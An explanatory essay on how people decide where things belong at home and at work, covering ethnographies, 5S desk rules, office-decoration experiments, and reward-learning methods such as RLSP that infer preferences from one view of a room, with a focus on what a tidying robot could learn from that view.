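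Another interviewee, Mabel, applied different standards to two surfaces. Her husband liked to leave his keys, cards or ring on a shelf beside a plant, but she moved them to the dining table. The table was in constant use, so a few more things on it did no harm. The shelf held photographs and wedding gifts, and she wanted it to stay as it was. A floor plan would not show this difference, since both are flat surfaces within reach of the door. Other interviewees tolerated clutter up to a point. Abby normally cleared her kitchen counter two or three times a week, or once a week if she had deadlines, but tidied it immediately if it became too crowded. Jessie left her pantry alone until she had to dig through it to pack her daughter's lunch.

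The interviews explain these judgements well but come from a narrow group. Abarashi recruited through social media, starting with LinkedIn, and ten of the 22 participants worked or studied at a university. The study also included only one person from each household and excluded anyone who did not regularly help to keep the home tidy. Hallie's partner, for example, may think the sofa is a fine place for a coat. A robot instructed only by the tidiest person in the house would enforce one side of that disagreement.

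In *Understanding Clutter*, Miller (2018) takes much the same view of clutter as Douglas took of dirt. The work is a University of Leeds doctoral thesis based on research with people who hoard and people who don't.

### What the rules depend on

The table sorts these customs and household rules by the conditions that decide where something may go. A dash means that the condition has no clear role in accounts of the custom.

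| | Kind of object | User | Time or occasion | Past contact | Who may handle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Romani and Traveller washing** | Upper-body clothes, lower-body clothes, dishes | Men's and women's clothes apart | Stricter during menstruation and for 40 days after a birth | Whatever has washed a body stays away from dishes | Menstruating women do not prepare food |
| **Kosher kitchens** | Meat, dairy and neutral utensils | — | Separate dishes for Passover | Hot contact with meat or milk, and how recent it was | A non-Jew does not pour uncooked wine |
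| **Japanese footwear** | Outdoor shoes, house slippers, toilet slippers | — | — | Where the soles have been | — |
| **Hindu leftovers** | Food, and objects that pass between people | Close relatives may share; a servant may eat an employer's leftovers but not the reverse | — | Who has eaten from it | Some people put an object down instead of handing it over |
| **French homes (Dion and colleagues)** | Toys in one box, or a box for each kind or set | — | Owners break their own rules on some occasions | — | A sister-in-law's tidying caused shame |
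| **New Zealand homes (Abarashi)** | Display pieces, things in daily use | A partner's coat or papers | How long the object will probably stay | — | Lesley moves her partner's papers without telling him |

Past contact matters in all four traditional customs but in neither set of photographed homes. That could be a real difference between inherited and private rules, but it may have come from the researchers' questions, which were about tidiness and mess. Most participants probably also had a rule about which cloth wipes the toilet, but had no particular reason to mention it when describing a messy shelf.

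A camera can help most with the rules in the first column. The robot can recognise a plate, and often tell a meat plate from a dairy one by its pattern. Rules about who uses an object or what it has touched are harder for the robot. The rules in the last column are harder still, because Lesley's partner and the woman with the cupboards might never mention a rule until somebody broke it.

One household can also combine conditions. In a kosher kitchen at Passover, a steel pan has to be the right kind of pan, come from the right set and have the right history before it may go on the stove. If a robot learned each condition separately and got each one right nine times out of ten, it would get all three right about 73% of the time, assuming independent errors.

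### Rules people state and rules they follow

Ethnographers such as Okely spend long periods among the people they write about and can find out why a family has two bowls, but they rarely count how many families do. An account of Romani washing can show that some households own four washing machines without showing whether that is one household in three or one in a thousand. Writers also tend to record the strictest version of a custom, because there is little to describe about a family that puts everything in one machine.

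People also don't always follow the rules they state. Some Jewish families keep separate dishes at home but eat from any plate in a restaurant. The Romani rule about upper floors survived after many people had stopped following it. Van der Geest's evidence on hygiene suggests that people may also be laxer when nobody is looking. In the photograph studies, the researchers heard what people said about their homes but didn't watch them tidy, so they couldn't check whether the two matched. Abby may believe that she clears her counter two or three times a week. A robot in her kitchen would soon have a more accurate count, but it wouldn't know whether to follow her habits or her intentions.

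For these reasons, the ethnographies are better evidence of which kinds of rule a robot must be able to represent than of how likely each rule is in any particular home. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen in Leeds or Kolkata can't use them to estimate the probability of a rule about washing bowls or leftovers.

### One room, two occupants

Experiments can supply the numbers that ethnographies lack, but on simpler questions. Thébaud, Kornrich and Ruppanner (2021), in *Good Housekeeping, Great Expectations*, tested whether people judge the same room differently when they think a man or a woman lives there. The 327 men and 295 women in the study each saw one photograph of a small living room and kitchen, randomly assigned to be either fairly tidy or cluttered with dirty dishes and clothes. The researchers told them that the room belonged to either "John" or "Jennifer".

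Men and women who looked at the photographs agreed about how messy the room was and how urgently it needed cleaning. But participants judged the tidy room less clean when it was Jennifer's than when it was John's, and expected guests to disapprove of it more. The name had smaller and less consistent effects for the cluttered room. Participants judged John's character more harshly than Jennifer's, which the researchers attribute to a stereotype that men are lazy, but they did not expect visitors to judge him more harshly.

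A much larger experiment did not find the same effect on how messy a room seems. Pessin and Munger (2026), in *Beyond Text*, showed 2,994 Americans five scenes each. Each scene paired an AI-generated picture of a kitchen or living room with an AI-generated portrait of the person who lived there. The occupant's gender had no significant effect on how messy respondents found the room or on what they expected a visitor to think.

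Pessin and Munger suspect that their method explains the difference. A portrait carries more information than a first name, and respondents who see five scenes with many varying details may pay less attention to any one detail. They have not tested this interpretation. Until someone does, the claim that people see more mess in a woman's home rests on the smaller study and may hold only in some settings.

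In both experiments, people held women more responsible for cleaning. In Pessin and Munger's data, a full-time job lowered a person's share of the responsibility by about one point on a five-point scale, and being a woman raised it by about a quarter of a point. Most of the gender gap came from couples in which both partners worked full-time. This norm concerns who should tidy, so a robot can't learn from it where things go. But it could affect who instructs the robot and whom people blame when the robot misplaces something.

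Respondents also disagreed a good deal about what counts as very messy. On a slider from 0 to 100, the tidy rooms averaged about 3. The messy rooms averaged 77 when the mess came from adults and 81 when it came from children, with standard deviations of about 22 and 18 points. Some people gave quite low scores to rooms designed to be messy, while others gave them 100. Some of that spread must come from differences between the pictures and in how people use a slider, so it overstates how much two people would disagree about one room. But a system trained on the average would still be too fussy for some of these respondents and too relaxed for others.

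Respondents thought children's mess looked worse than adults' mess but expected a visitor to judge the occupant less harshly for it. Pessin and Munger suggest that having children serves as an excuse. A robot that tidied the messiest-looking areas first could spend its time on the toys, which a guest would more readily excuse, and leave the adults' clothes on the sofa.

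## Order at work: piles, clear desks and marked positions

The people who rated those pictures of messy rooms didn't have to work in them. Papers that look like clutter to a visitor may be where the desk's owner needs them for a half-finished job. Employers also have more say over desks than relatives usually have over kitchen cupboards. They can write down where things go, mark the places with tape and inspect the desks.

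### Filing and piling

For *How Do People Organize Their Desks?* (1983), Thomas Malone interviewed ten office workers to learn what computer systems for offices should do. He distinguished files, which have titles and follow a deliberate order such as the alphabet, from piles, which often have neither. People made piles partly because choosing a category for a document takes effort, especially before they know what they will need it for, and partly because a pile in plain view reminded them of work they still had to do. Documents in a filing cabinet are easier to find, but they don't provide that reminder.

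It is less certain how well people find things in their own piles. Malone reported that they were surprisingly good at it. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1995), in *The Intelligent Use of Space*, calls that evidence anecdotal and contrasts it with a 1991 study by the psychologist Mark Lansdale, who tested how well people remembered the positions of icons on a computer screen. They did poorly, and most often complained that the positions were arbitrary. They did much better when they could use a system that made sense for the objects. This suggests that people can find a document in a pile if they had a reason for putting it there, and that a colleague who doesn't know the reason will have more trouble.

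### Arranging things to save thought

Kirsh studied videos of people cooking, assembling and packing, watched people in supermarkets and workshops, and ran experiments with the computer game Tetris. He concluded that people constantly arrange objects to simplify choices, make differences easier to see and save themselves mental work.

One cook he filmed wanted to spread slices of tomato, mushroom and pepper evenly around an oval platter she had never used before. She laid out each vegetable in a row instead of counting the slices and measuring the platter. People judge length more accurately than the size of a heap, so she could see at a glance how much of each was left. A helpful guest who tidied the rows into three bowls would have taken away her way of keeping track.

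Other arrangements mark differences that are hard to see. Washed and unwashed tomatoes look alike, so cooks put them in different places. A French cook who had measured a piece of butter laid her knife on it, apparently to mark it as the piece to use. Kirsh admits that this also kept the counter clean and left the knife easy to pick up. Engineers leave rags on hot pipes to warn people not to touch them. A tidying robot could easily mistake the rag for litter and remove it, and the next person to grab the pipe would burn their hand.

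Kirsh found that carpenters tidy up only partly while they work, because they may need an offcut to protect a surface from a clamp. But the more offcuts they keep, the harder it is to notice the useful one.

Kirsh separates the informational use of an arrangement from its physical use by imagining an oracle that instantly answers any question about the task. The oracle could tell the cook which piece of butter she had measured, so she would not need the knife as a marker, but she would still have to cut the butter herself. When somebody disturbs a purely informational arrangement, the information is lost but the objects are unharmed, so an inventory taken before and after would show no damage.

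This account rests mainly on Kirsh's interpretation of what skilled people did, and he says that nobody can meaningfully estimate how much thinking their arrangements save. He also warns that a novice may not notice an expert's arrangement. Chess experts can remember far more of a position after one glimpse than novices can after many, because they recognise patterns that novices don't. So an observer who sees no order on a desk has only weak evidence that there is none.

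### One pile of invoices

Suppose an accounts clerk keeps eight invoices in a pile beside the keyboard because the clerk wants to finish them today. The one due first is on top. Three lie sideways because the clerk is waiting for answers from the suppliers. The pile rests on a contract that the clerk uses to check the prices.

If a colleague squares up the pile, the clerk still has the invoices in order of urgency but can no longer see which three to leave alone. If the colleague files them alphabetically, the clerk also loses the order and the link to the contract, and may forget about the invoices. But anyone in the office can then find an invoice by the supplier's name, which could matter more than the clerk's convenience if the clerk is ill tomorrow.

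Eight invoices can be stacked in 40,320 different orders. If each one can lie straight or sideways, every order has 256 versions, for a total of about 10.3 million arrangements. Turning every invoice straight leaves 40,320 of these, and filing them alphabetically leaves one. Most of the differences mean nothing to the clerk who made the pile, but a stranger doesn't know which ones matter. A robot with a good camera could record the pile and rebuild it exactly without having learned what the arrangement means, so it would have no basis for choosing which way to turn a ninth invoice.

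Robotics research on why people put things where they do has paid little attention to objects left out as reminders. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, asked 63 people to arrange objects in computer-generated kitchens and living rooms and to rate statements about their reasons. The ratings fell into four groups: how well an object fits the space, how easy it is to reach, whether it is near related things, and whether other people would expect to find it there. None of these covers leaving something out as a reminder, and one statement was about avoiding placements that "would look messy or unusual to others".

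The participants had no unfinished work in these imaginary rooms, so the study could hardly have detected things left out as reminders. They still disagreed a good deal. The average overlap between two people's arrangements was 0.27, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two people who put four out of ten objects in the same place would score about that.

### 5S and the painted outline

Factories have good reasons to prefer an order that everyone can read. Several people may use the same spanner in a day, and none of them should have to guess where the last person left it. The Japanese method called 5S takes its name from five activities. Kobayashi, Gapp and Fisher (2006), in *5S Improvement Tool or Business Strategy*, describe them as the management writer Takashi Osada defined them, and also give the English names that another writer, Hiroyuki Hirano, used to promote the method in the West:

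- *Seiri*, or "sort": workers separate what they need from what they don't.
- *Seiton*, or "set": they give each thing a place where people can get it quickly, and keep improving the layout.
- *Seisō*, or "shine": they clean, and inspect the machines as they do so, because a speck of dust can cause a breakdown.
- *Seiketsu*, or "standardise": they keep up the first three, helped by colours, tags and symbols that make the right state visible.
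- *Shitsuke*, or "sustain": they practise until all this becomes normal behaviour.

In a workshop, someone might paint the outline of each tool on the board where it hangs. A new worker can then see both that the spanner is missing and where it goes. By contrast, when a clerk's invoices are moved, nothing shows where they belong.

After the Second World War, Japanese companies developed 5S alongside American ideas about maintenance and quality, and Toyota made it part of its production system. It later spread abroad with "lean" management, in which companies try to eliminate activities that use resources without creating value.

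To find out whether 5S had changed as it spread from Japan, Kobayashi and colleagues compared what organisations wrote about it on 24 Japanese web pages and 15 from Australia and New Zealand. The most frequent concept on the Japanese pages was improvement, which often appeared together with rearranging things. On the Australian and New Zealand pages it was place, as in "everything in its place". The researchers concluded that Japanese organisations treated 5S as a philosophy for work and home, while Australian and New Zealand organisations treated it as a cleaning technique. Kobayashi, Fisher and Gapp (2008) drew a similar contrast between Japan and both Britain and the United States in *Business improvement strategy or useful tool*, based on the websites of 217 businesses.

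A company's website is better evidence of how it wants to look than of what its staff do, so these studies can't show that Japanese workers feel differently about tape on their desks. But a robot would need to treat a painted outline differently under the two versions of 5S. If workers keep improving the layout, the outline is only their best idea so far, and they may move it next week. If 5S just means putting everything in its place, the robot can rely on the outline to show where an object belongs.

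Japanese offices can also be strict. In Japan Intercultural Consulting's *5S in Japan*, an American describes working for a Japanese company that valued her work but always criticised her messy desk. At one point she had so many papers under it that she had to sit sideways. The criticism suggests that employees there were expected to keep a tidy desk even if their work was good.

According to *The Relative Benefits of Green Versus Lean Office Space* (Nieuwenhuis, Knight and colleagues, 2014), Western managers had been applying factory methods to offices since the middle of the twentieth century when the "lean office" became a distinct idea in the 1990s. Many managers now insist that staff remove plants, pictures, souvenirs, food and anything else the job does not directly require. This copies the look of a well-run workshop, but a spanner has the same place all year, whereas the right place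 for an invoice changes as the clerk deals with it. A labelled tray for unanswered queries would help, but someone first has to find out that the clerk needs one.

### Black tape at the tax office

The best-known dispute over desk rules involved the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). Accountancy Age's *HMRC indulges in desk clutter ‘madness’* (2007) reported that staff at Longbenton, in north-east England, had black tape on their desks showing where to put things. It also repeated a Daily Telegraph claim that someone had asked an employee whether a banana was "active" or "inactive".

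The evidence for the tape is good. Recruiter's *Keep it clean and lean* (2012) quotes a spokesman for the authority, who defended the policy and said that part of the Lean programme was to keep only essential items to hand. The evidence for the banana is weaker, since it comes from a spokesman for the Public and Commercial Services Union, which opposed the programme. According to him, workers had to clear away a banana unless they were going to eat it. The union was also Recruiter's source for the claim that the scheme cost £7.4 million nationally.

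Other offices had similar rules. iSixSigma's *Lean madness* quotes a report in The Times that the authority had asked staff to remove photographs, food and mobile phones. CBS News' *The Guanteddymo Bay Backlash* repeats a story that reached CBS third-hand, through a Guardian blog. In it, staff at one office said that management had locked their teddy bears in a glass case, where staff could see but not touch them.

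The Times linked the Lean programme to a protest in which 14,000 civil servants did no more than their contracts required. They were not necessarily all protesting about desks. Personnel Today reports that the system measured each person's hourly output, and that the union objected to excessive monitoring, less skilled work and the risk of repetitive strain injury. *Lean and mean in the civil service* (Carter, Danford and colleagues, 2011) found through detailed fieldwork that Lean harmed both the authority's employees and its service to the public. That finding also covers the whole programme, so it doesn't show how much harm the tape did.

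If someone did ask about the banana, it was a sensible question, because whether the banana was clutter depended on what its owner planned to do with it, as with the fruit Hallie was taking to a friend. Nobody could tell what the owner planned by looking at the desk.

### Who does the arranging

Experiments can separate the effect of a bare desk from the effect of having someone else impose it. Knight and Haslam (2010), in *The Relative Merits of Lean, Enriched, and Empowered Offices*, tested 112 people in a small windowless office at a British university, then 47 office workers in a commercial office in London. They randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions. Some worked in a bare room, and others in a room the experimenter had decorated with six plants and six pictures. A third group could arrange as many or as few of the same plants and pictures as they liked. The last group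 did the same, but the experimenter then thanked them and rearranged everything.

The participants in the first experiment sorted three shuffled packs of cards and crossed out every letter "b" in a magazine article. The office workers did the same letter task, but instead of cards they sorted company memos and answered questions about the memos. The table shows the average total time and how psychologically comfortable people felt, on a scale from 1 to 7.

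| Room | Time, first experiment | Time, office workers | Comfort, first experiment | Comfort, office workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bare** | 22.8 min | 40.5 min | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| **Decorated by the experimenter** | 19.6 min | 33.5 min | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| **Arranged by the participant** | 16.7 min | 27.4 min | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| **Arranged by the participant, then overridden** | 20.5 min | 36.9 min | 4.2 | 3.2 |

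People who arranged their own room took 26% less time than those in the bare room in the first experiment and 32% less in the second, without making more mistakes. Knight and Haslam describe this as a rise in productivity of up to 32%, but someone who needs 32% less time for a task can do about 48% more of it in an hour.

There is weaker evidence that arranging a room oneself is better than having someone else decorate it. The difference in total time between those two groups was statistically significant in the first experiment but not among the office workers, where each group had only about a dozen people. The office workers who arranged the room themselves were still significantly faster at the letter task.

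The overridden group, like the decorated group, ended up with plants and pictures where the experimenter wanted them. Yet they felt almost as uncomfortable as people in the bare room, and the office workers among them made more mistakes with the memos than those in the decorated and self-arranged rooms. Photographs of a decorated room and an overridden one could look the same, because they wouldn't show that the experimenter had undone someone's own arrangement a few minutes earlier. Among people who kept their own arrangement, choosing a sparse room or a full one made no significant difference. Knight later told Dynamic Business that someone who likes a lean space is just as productive in it, but that imposing one "is the worst you can do".

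A review on the trade site IEQ Indoor Plants (2013) called the overridden condition less realistic than the others and pointed out that being invited to decorate a room, then seeing someone undo the work five minutes later, would be deflating, even humiliating. Some of the discomfort may therefore have come from the insult rather than from losing control of the room. Knight also ran the trials himself and knew which condition each person was in. A plant company and a furniture company co-sponsored the research, though they had more to gain from showing that decorated rooms beat bare ones than from showing that workers should do the decorating.

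Three later field experiments, by a team that included Knight and Haslam, support only part of the result. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A “Green” Office May Beat a “Lean” Office*, adding plants to a bare workplace raised productivity by 15%. The experiments compared workplaces with and without plants, so they did not test whether it matters who arranges them.

Knight and Haslam's participants spent a short time in an unfamiliar room and arranged decorations, not their own papers. The researchers suspected that overriding someone in their established office would have a stronger effect, but did not test this. If they are right, a clerk whose pile someone has squared up might suffer both from losing the information and from having no say.

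### What a stranger can read

A robot can see a painted outline and the spanner that belongs in it, and if the employer has written the rule down, it can work from the text too. But neither the outline nor the text shows whether anyone still enforces the rule. If every stapler in an office lies outside its taped rectangle, the staff may have had a busy afternoon, or the rule may have lapsed when the manager who wanted it left. As with the floor cloth, the robot could tell which from how people react.

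People who know the work can read some unmarked arrangements. Kirsh observes that an unwashed vegetable beside a sink effectively carries a "wash me" label, and a mechanic who finds the parts of an alternator laid out in a line can guess that the line gives the order for putting them back. The order is harder to guess if the parts are in several clusters, because each mechanic may group them differently.

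The clerk's rule that sideways invoices are waiting for an answer is even harder to learn, since the clerk invented it and nobody else uses it. A single view of the desk would show three sideways sheets but not why they are sideways. The clerk could explain the rule in a sentence, but people can't always explain their arrangements, and Kirsh found that they use some of them without realising it.

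Some of what the clerk knows may conflict with the employer's written policy. If the policy requires clear desks at six o'clock and the pile is still there at ten past, the robot will probably clear the desk unless someone tells it not to, because it can read the policy but not the clerk's reason for leaving the pile out.

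## What one look at an arranged room can reveal

Snapshot inference means inferring what people want from a single view of a room they have already arranged. For example, if someone stacked invoices on a clerk's desk, turned three of them sideways and left them out, their position is evidence of what that person wanted. The method is attractive for a robot on its first day in a home because it needs no instructions, labels or demonstrations.

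People easily infer what others want from how a room is arranged. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of walking into a room that contains an elaborate house of cards. A visitor immediately takes more care, even if they have never been in that situation. Someone must have stacked the cards, and one careless movement would have knocked them down, so somebody must have wanted them standing.

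### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this intuition into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase in its path. A robot that follows only her instruction will drive through it. But Alice has been walking around the room herself, and the vase is still whole. Relatively few ways of moving about would have left it intact, so she probably cares about it.

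RLSP describes what Alice wants with a reward function:

r(s) = θ · f(s)

Here s is the state of the room. The list f(s) describes that state in numbers called features, such as how many vases are broken and how many apples are in a basket. The list θ contains a weight for each feature. The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. If a broken vase has a weight of −5 and an apple in the basket has a weight of +1, a room with one broken vase and two apples in the basket has a reward of −3. The researchers chose the features by hand, and the algorithm has to find the weights.

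It judges a set of weights by how likely they make the room that the robot sees, s₀. The robot didn't see how the room got that way, so it has to allow for everything Alice might have done:

p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(past, s₀ | θ) over all possible pasts

A possible past is a sequence of states and actions that ends in the observed room. Its probability is the chance of its starting point, multiplied by the chance that Alice would take each action and the chance that each action would have the result it did. The model of Alice allows for mistakes. She chooses almost at random between actions that are about equally good for her, but when one action is much better than the others, she nearly always takes it.

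The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights. It works out which pasts could have produced the room and how probable each one is, then averages the features in them. It compares this average with the average from simulations in which a person with the guessed weights acts from the same starting points but doesn't have to end up in the observed room. If the guess is that Alice doesn't mind broken vases, she will break the vase in some of these simulations but in none of the pasts that fit the room, so the algorithm lowers the weight on broken vases. It repeats this until the two averages match.

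An intact vase can be good evidence that the people who use a room care about it. Suppose four equally short routes cross the room and one of them goes through the vase. Someone who doesn't care about the vase will leave it whole on three crossings out of four, so an intact vase means little after one crossing. After ten crossings, the chance that a careless person has left it whole is only about 6%. The robot doesn't need to have watched any of the crossings, because a vase that broke on any of them would still be broken.

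### Vases, trains and apples

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. These rooms were small enough for a computer to consider every possible past. In most of the tests, the robot combined an incomplete instruction with the weights it had inferred from one view of the room. At first, the researchers also told the robot where Alice had started.

In the room with the vase, the robot went around the vase to reach the purple door. It also inferred that Alice slightly liked standing on carpets, because the likely routes to the door she had reached usually crossed one. This inference did no harm in the test, but it shows how a system can mistake an effect of the floor plan for a preference.

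The researchers then added a toy train that ran around a track and would break if the robot stepped on it. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train intact but didn't care where on the track it was, since the train moved by itself. A rival method that penalised any change to the room broke the train immediately to keep it in the same place.

In the apple test, the robot received no useful instruction. Two apples lay in a basket that had been empty when Alice started, and more were growing on three trees. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, and the robot continued picking them. This is the most promising result for a tidying robot, because the robot found a job to do as well as something to avoid.

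In another test, the train needed a new battery every ten steps. One of the two spare batteries was gone and the train was running. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked having batteries around, since either motive would have led her to do nearly the same thing. The robot put the remaining battery in the train, as Alice would have wanted, though it was partly wrong about her reasons. It might have done worse if it had found a drawer full of batteries.

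RLSP failed when the vase stood far from Alice's route. She would never have walked into it on her way to her goal, so the intact vase was no evidence of whether she cared about it. The robot gave the vase a weight of almost zero and drove over it.

The robot did better when the researchers repeated the tests without giving it Alice's starting point, so that it treated every starting point as equally likely. Some of the imagined routes now passed through the distant vase, and the robot inferred that Alice had avoided breaking it. The spurious liking for carpets also disappeared. But the distant vase survived only because the robot wrongly inferred that Alice had avoided it, when it had never been in her way. In a real home, many objects sit where nobody goes, such as a box on top of a wardrobe that will stay there for years whether its owner treasures it or has forgotten it.

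### How long the person had been acting

RLSP also requires the number of steps Alice took before the robot arrived. Shah and colleagues varied the robot's estimate of this number. When the estimate was too low, the robot learned little, because one or two actions could have served many different goals.

When the robot overestimated how long Alice had been acting, it still learned what to avoid, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that someone has been careful. But it became worse at finding jobs to do. It concluded that Alice couldn't have wanted apples very much if she had collected only two in 100 steps. In the battery test, it inferred an odd history in which Alice had waited until the 98th step to put the battery in the train.

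Shoes by the back door probably belong there if they have been there for months, but if someone left them there five minutes ago, their position is weak evidence of where they belong. Dust on them might help a robot tell the difference.

Researchers disagree about how serious this weakness is. Shah and colleagues found that performance declined gradually, and that in the worst case the robot did about as well as if it had just followed its instruction. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023), Chandra, Chen and colleagues call RLSP "highly sensitive" to the setting. Both descriptions fit the tests, but falling back on the instruction helps less with tidying. A robot told to go to a door can still go there if it learns nothing from the room, but one told only to tidy up has no specific instruction to follow.

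### Later versions

The original algorithm adds up all possible pasts, which is infeasible for a real kitchen. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) sampled possible pasts instead. Their system, Deep RLSP, learns to simulate backwards from the observed state. It then simulates forwards from the starting points it inferred and adjusts the weights until the forward and backward simulations agree.

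Deep RLSP also learns its own features, but separately from the weights, and any snapshot method needs this separation. If a system could invent features while explaining a single view, it could give a reward of 1 to the room exactly as it found it and 0 to every other room. That would explain the view perfectly but be useless once anything in the room changed. The features therefore have to come from something other than explaining the view, and they limit what the system can learn, since a system with no feature for "floor cloth in the left basin" can't learn a rule about it.

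The tests used simulated bodies instead of rooms. Deep RLSP learned to balance a two-legged "half-cheetah" on its front leg from one frozen moment of it balancing that way. The half-cheetah balanced fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. The frozen moment included the speed of each joint, which a photograph wouldn't show.

A much simpler method, which rewards states that resemble the observed one, sometimes did better than Deep RLSP. At running backwards, it scored about 12,400 from a single observed state, compared with 5,700 for Deep RLSP and 13,400 for a system trained on the true reward. But at balancing a pendulum, it scored 6 out of 1,000, while Deep RLSP scored 303. So simulating the past, as Deep RLSP does, doesn't always improve the result. For a room that is already tidy, "keep it looking like this" may be a reasonable goal, at least until a new object arrives.

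Lindner and colleagues list several practical obstacles to using the method. The models that simulate backwards were hard to train. The system also assumes that one person arranged everything, although real homes are often arranged by several people who have to work around each other. The researchers add that if Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, a robot could hardly tell from the mess how clean he would like it to be. RLSP is therefore least informative about the rooms that most need tidying, and any system that treats existing scenes as examples to follow has trouble when those scenes contain mistakes.

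Chandra and colleagues dropped two of RLSP's assumptions. Their method considers pasts of every length, so nobody has to specify how long the person had been acting. It also allows for the person not having finished, which suits real homes, where a snapshot often shows somebody in the middle of a task such as unpacking the shopping. They borrowed techniques from computer graphics, where programs trace rays of light backwards from the camera to the light source. In a grid of 49 squares, their method used ten simulated paths per possible goal and gave results comparable to those of an earlier method that needed more than 300,000.

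They also compared the method with the judgements of 200 people. In one task, someone had been spelling a word with six letter blocks when a fire alarm interrupted them. Participants looked at the blocks left on the table and judged which word the person had been spelling and which blocks they had touched. The algorithm's answers correlated strongly with the participants'. But the algorithm chose from a list of possible goals that the person could complete, and a rule like "Floor cloths never go in the left basin" is never completed.

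None of these three studies tested the idea in a real room. Researchers working on household robots have kept the idea of learning from how a room already looks, but they usually don't simulate how it came to look that way. Ramachandruni and Chernova's robot, for example, can detect which placements a person repeats, but it doesn't infer what the person did between arrangements.

### Two clean basins

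The kitchen with two basins shows what a single view can miss. Suppose the robot initially assigns a 5% probability to the rule that the left basin is for food only (all numbers here are invented). It then watches people wash things that aren't food, such as floor cloths and muddy boots. If the rule holds, they use the right-hand basin 98% of the time and the left one by mistake 2% of the time. If there is no rule, they use each basin half the time.

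Each use of the right basin multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 0.98 ÷ 0.5, or 1.96. A prior of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Five uses multiply the odds by about 29, and ten by about 837. The table also shows a robot with a prior of 0.1%.

| Washes that fit the rule | Prior of 5% | Prior of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 5% | 0.1% |
| **5** | 60% | 3% |
| **10** | 98% | 46% |
| **15** | 99.9% | 96% |

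The robot with the lower prior needs about six more washes to become equally confident. A robot that stays in the house would see them soon, but one that visits for an hour a week might take months. If someone uses the left basin even once after ten washes that fit the rule, the first robot's confidence drops from 98% to 64%, even if that person was a guest who didn't know the rule.

Now suppose the robot gets one look at the kitchen and sees two clean, empty basins. It would be just as likely to see this with the rule as without it, so the probability stays at 5%. The family may have kept the basins separate for 20 years, but unlike a vase, a rinsed basin doesn't show how it has been used. If the robot arrived while a floor cloth was soaking in the right basin, that would be about as much evidence as one wash and would raise the probability to 9%.

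Simulating the past doesn't solve this problem. The steel basins could look equally clean whether the family had always kept them separate or used them at random. RLSP works best when a careless act leaves a lasting, visible trace. Contamination often leaves no visible trace, so RLSP can learn little about the rules for avoiding it.

### The same washes from a habit and a norm

The 98% in the table is less impressive than it looks, because the rule was compared only with choosing a basin at random. The family might instead use the right basin out of habit, perhaps because it is closer to the cupboard where they keep the bucket, and the record of washes would be the same.

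Suppose the robot starts by giving a 5% chance to a norm, 15% to a habit and 80% to random choice, and that people with the habit also use the right basin 98% of the time. After ten washes that fit the pattern, the probability of random choice is close to zero, while the norm has risen to about 25% and the habit to about 75%. Watching 10,000 more washes won't help the robot tell the norm from the habit, because both predict every wash equally well. The habit stays three times as likely as the norm, as the robot assumed at the start.

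A model of household preferences can have this gap and still predict arrangements well. Fashae and colleagues built their four reasons for where people put things into a planning program, which produced arrangements close to those their participants had made. But none of the four reasons describes what people do when something is in the wrong place, so the program could put the cloth in the right basin without measuring how much a mistake would matter.

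Statisticians say that a quantity is not identifiable when no amount of data of a given kind could determine it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with infinite data. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. If R is the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, then an observer who sees only the best behaviour can't tell it apart from:

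R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ assigns any number to each state, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Changing R to R′ is like paying hikers for every metre they climb and charging them the same for every metre they descend. The total depends only on where they start and finish, so they have no reason to change their route. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same result for people who choose well but not perfectly. A robot that learned R′ instead of R would still behave correctly in the kitchen where it learned.

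States people never enter are a more serious problem. If the family never puts a floor cloth in the left basin, the penalty for doing so could be 1 point or 1,000, since either could be enough to deter them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this, in which rewards can change freely for events that have no chance of occurring under the observed behaviour. The size of the penalty matters when the right basin is full and the robot has to choose between using the left basin and leaving a dripping cloth on the floor.

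In theory, a person's occasional mistakes could help a robot work out how much they care about where things go, if people make fewer mistakes when the consequences are worse for them. The robot would need to see enough mistakes and know exactly how the consequences affect how often people make them. Even then, it couldn't tell from the mistake rate whether the person was avoiding their own annoyance or a telling-off from the family.

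The problem gets worse when a robot applies what it has learned to a new environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that if actions have different results there, and the reward can depend on those results, the learned reward may be essentially arbitrary wherever the results differ. A robot can face a version of this problem even in the same house, since it may drip or drop things where a person wouldn't.

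Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a proof that a learned reward is guaranteed to transfer if the environments differ in the right way. For the basins, the most informative day might be one when the right basin's drain is blocked. A person acting from habit would use the left basin, while someone who objected to that would carry the cloth up to the bath. This could separate a habit from something stronger, but a person with a strong private preference would also go upstairs.

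### When the link between wanting and doing is unknown

All these results assume that the observer knows how people turn what they want into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They modelled a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which contains all the person's reasoning, biases and bad habits. Together, R and p produce the person's behaviour, π, so p(R) = π. The observer sees π and has to work out both p and R.

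An AI system cannot work out what someone wants from their behaviour without further assumptions, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a way of turning wants into actions) would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who always puts the floor cloth in the right basin may want it there and be good at getting what they want. They may also want it in the left basin and always do the opposite of what they want, or they may want nothing in particular and follow a fixed routine.

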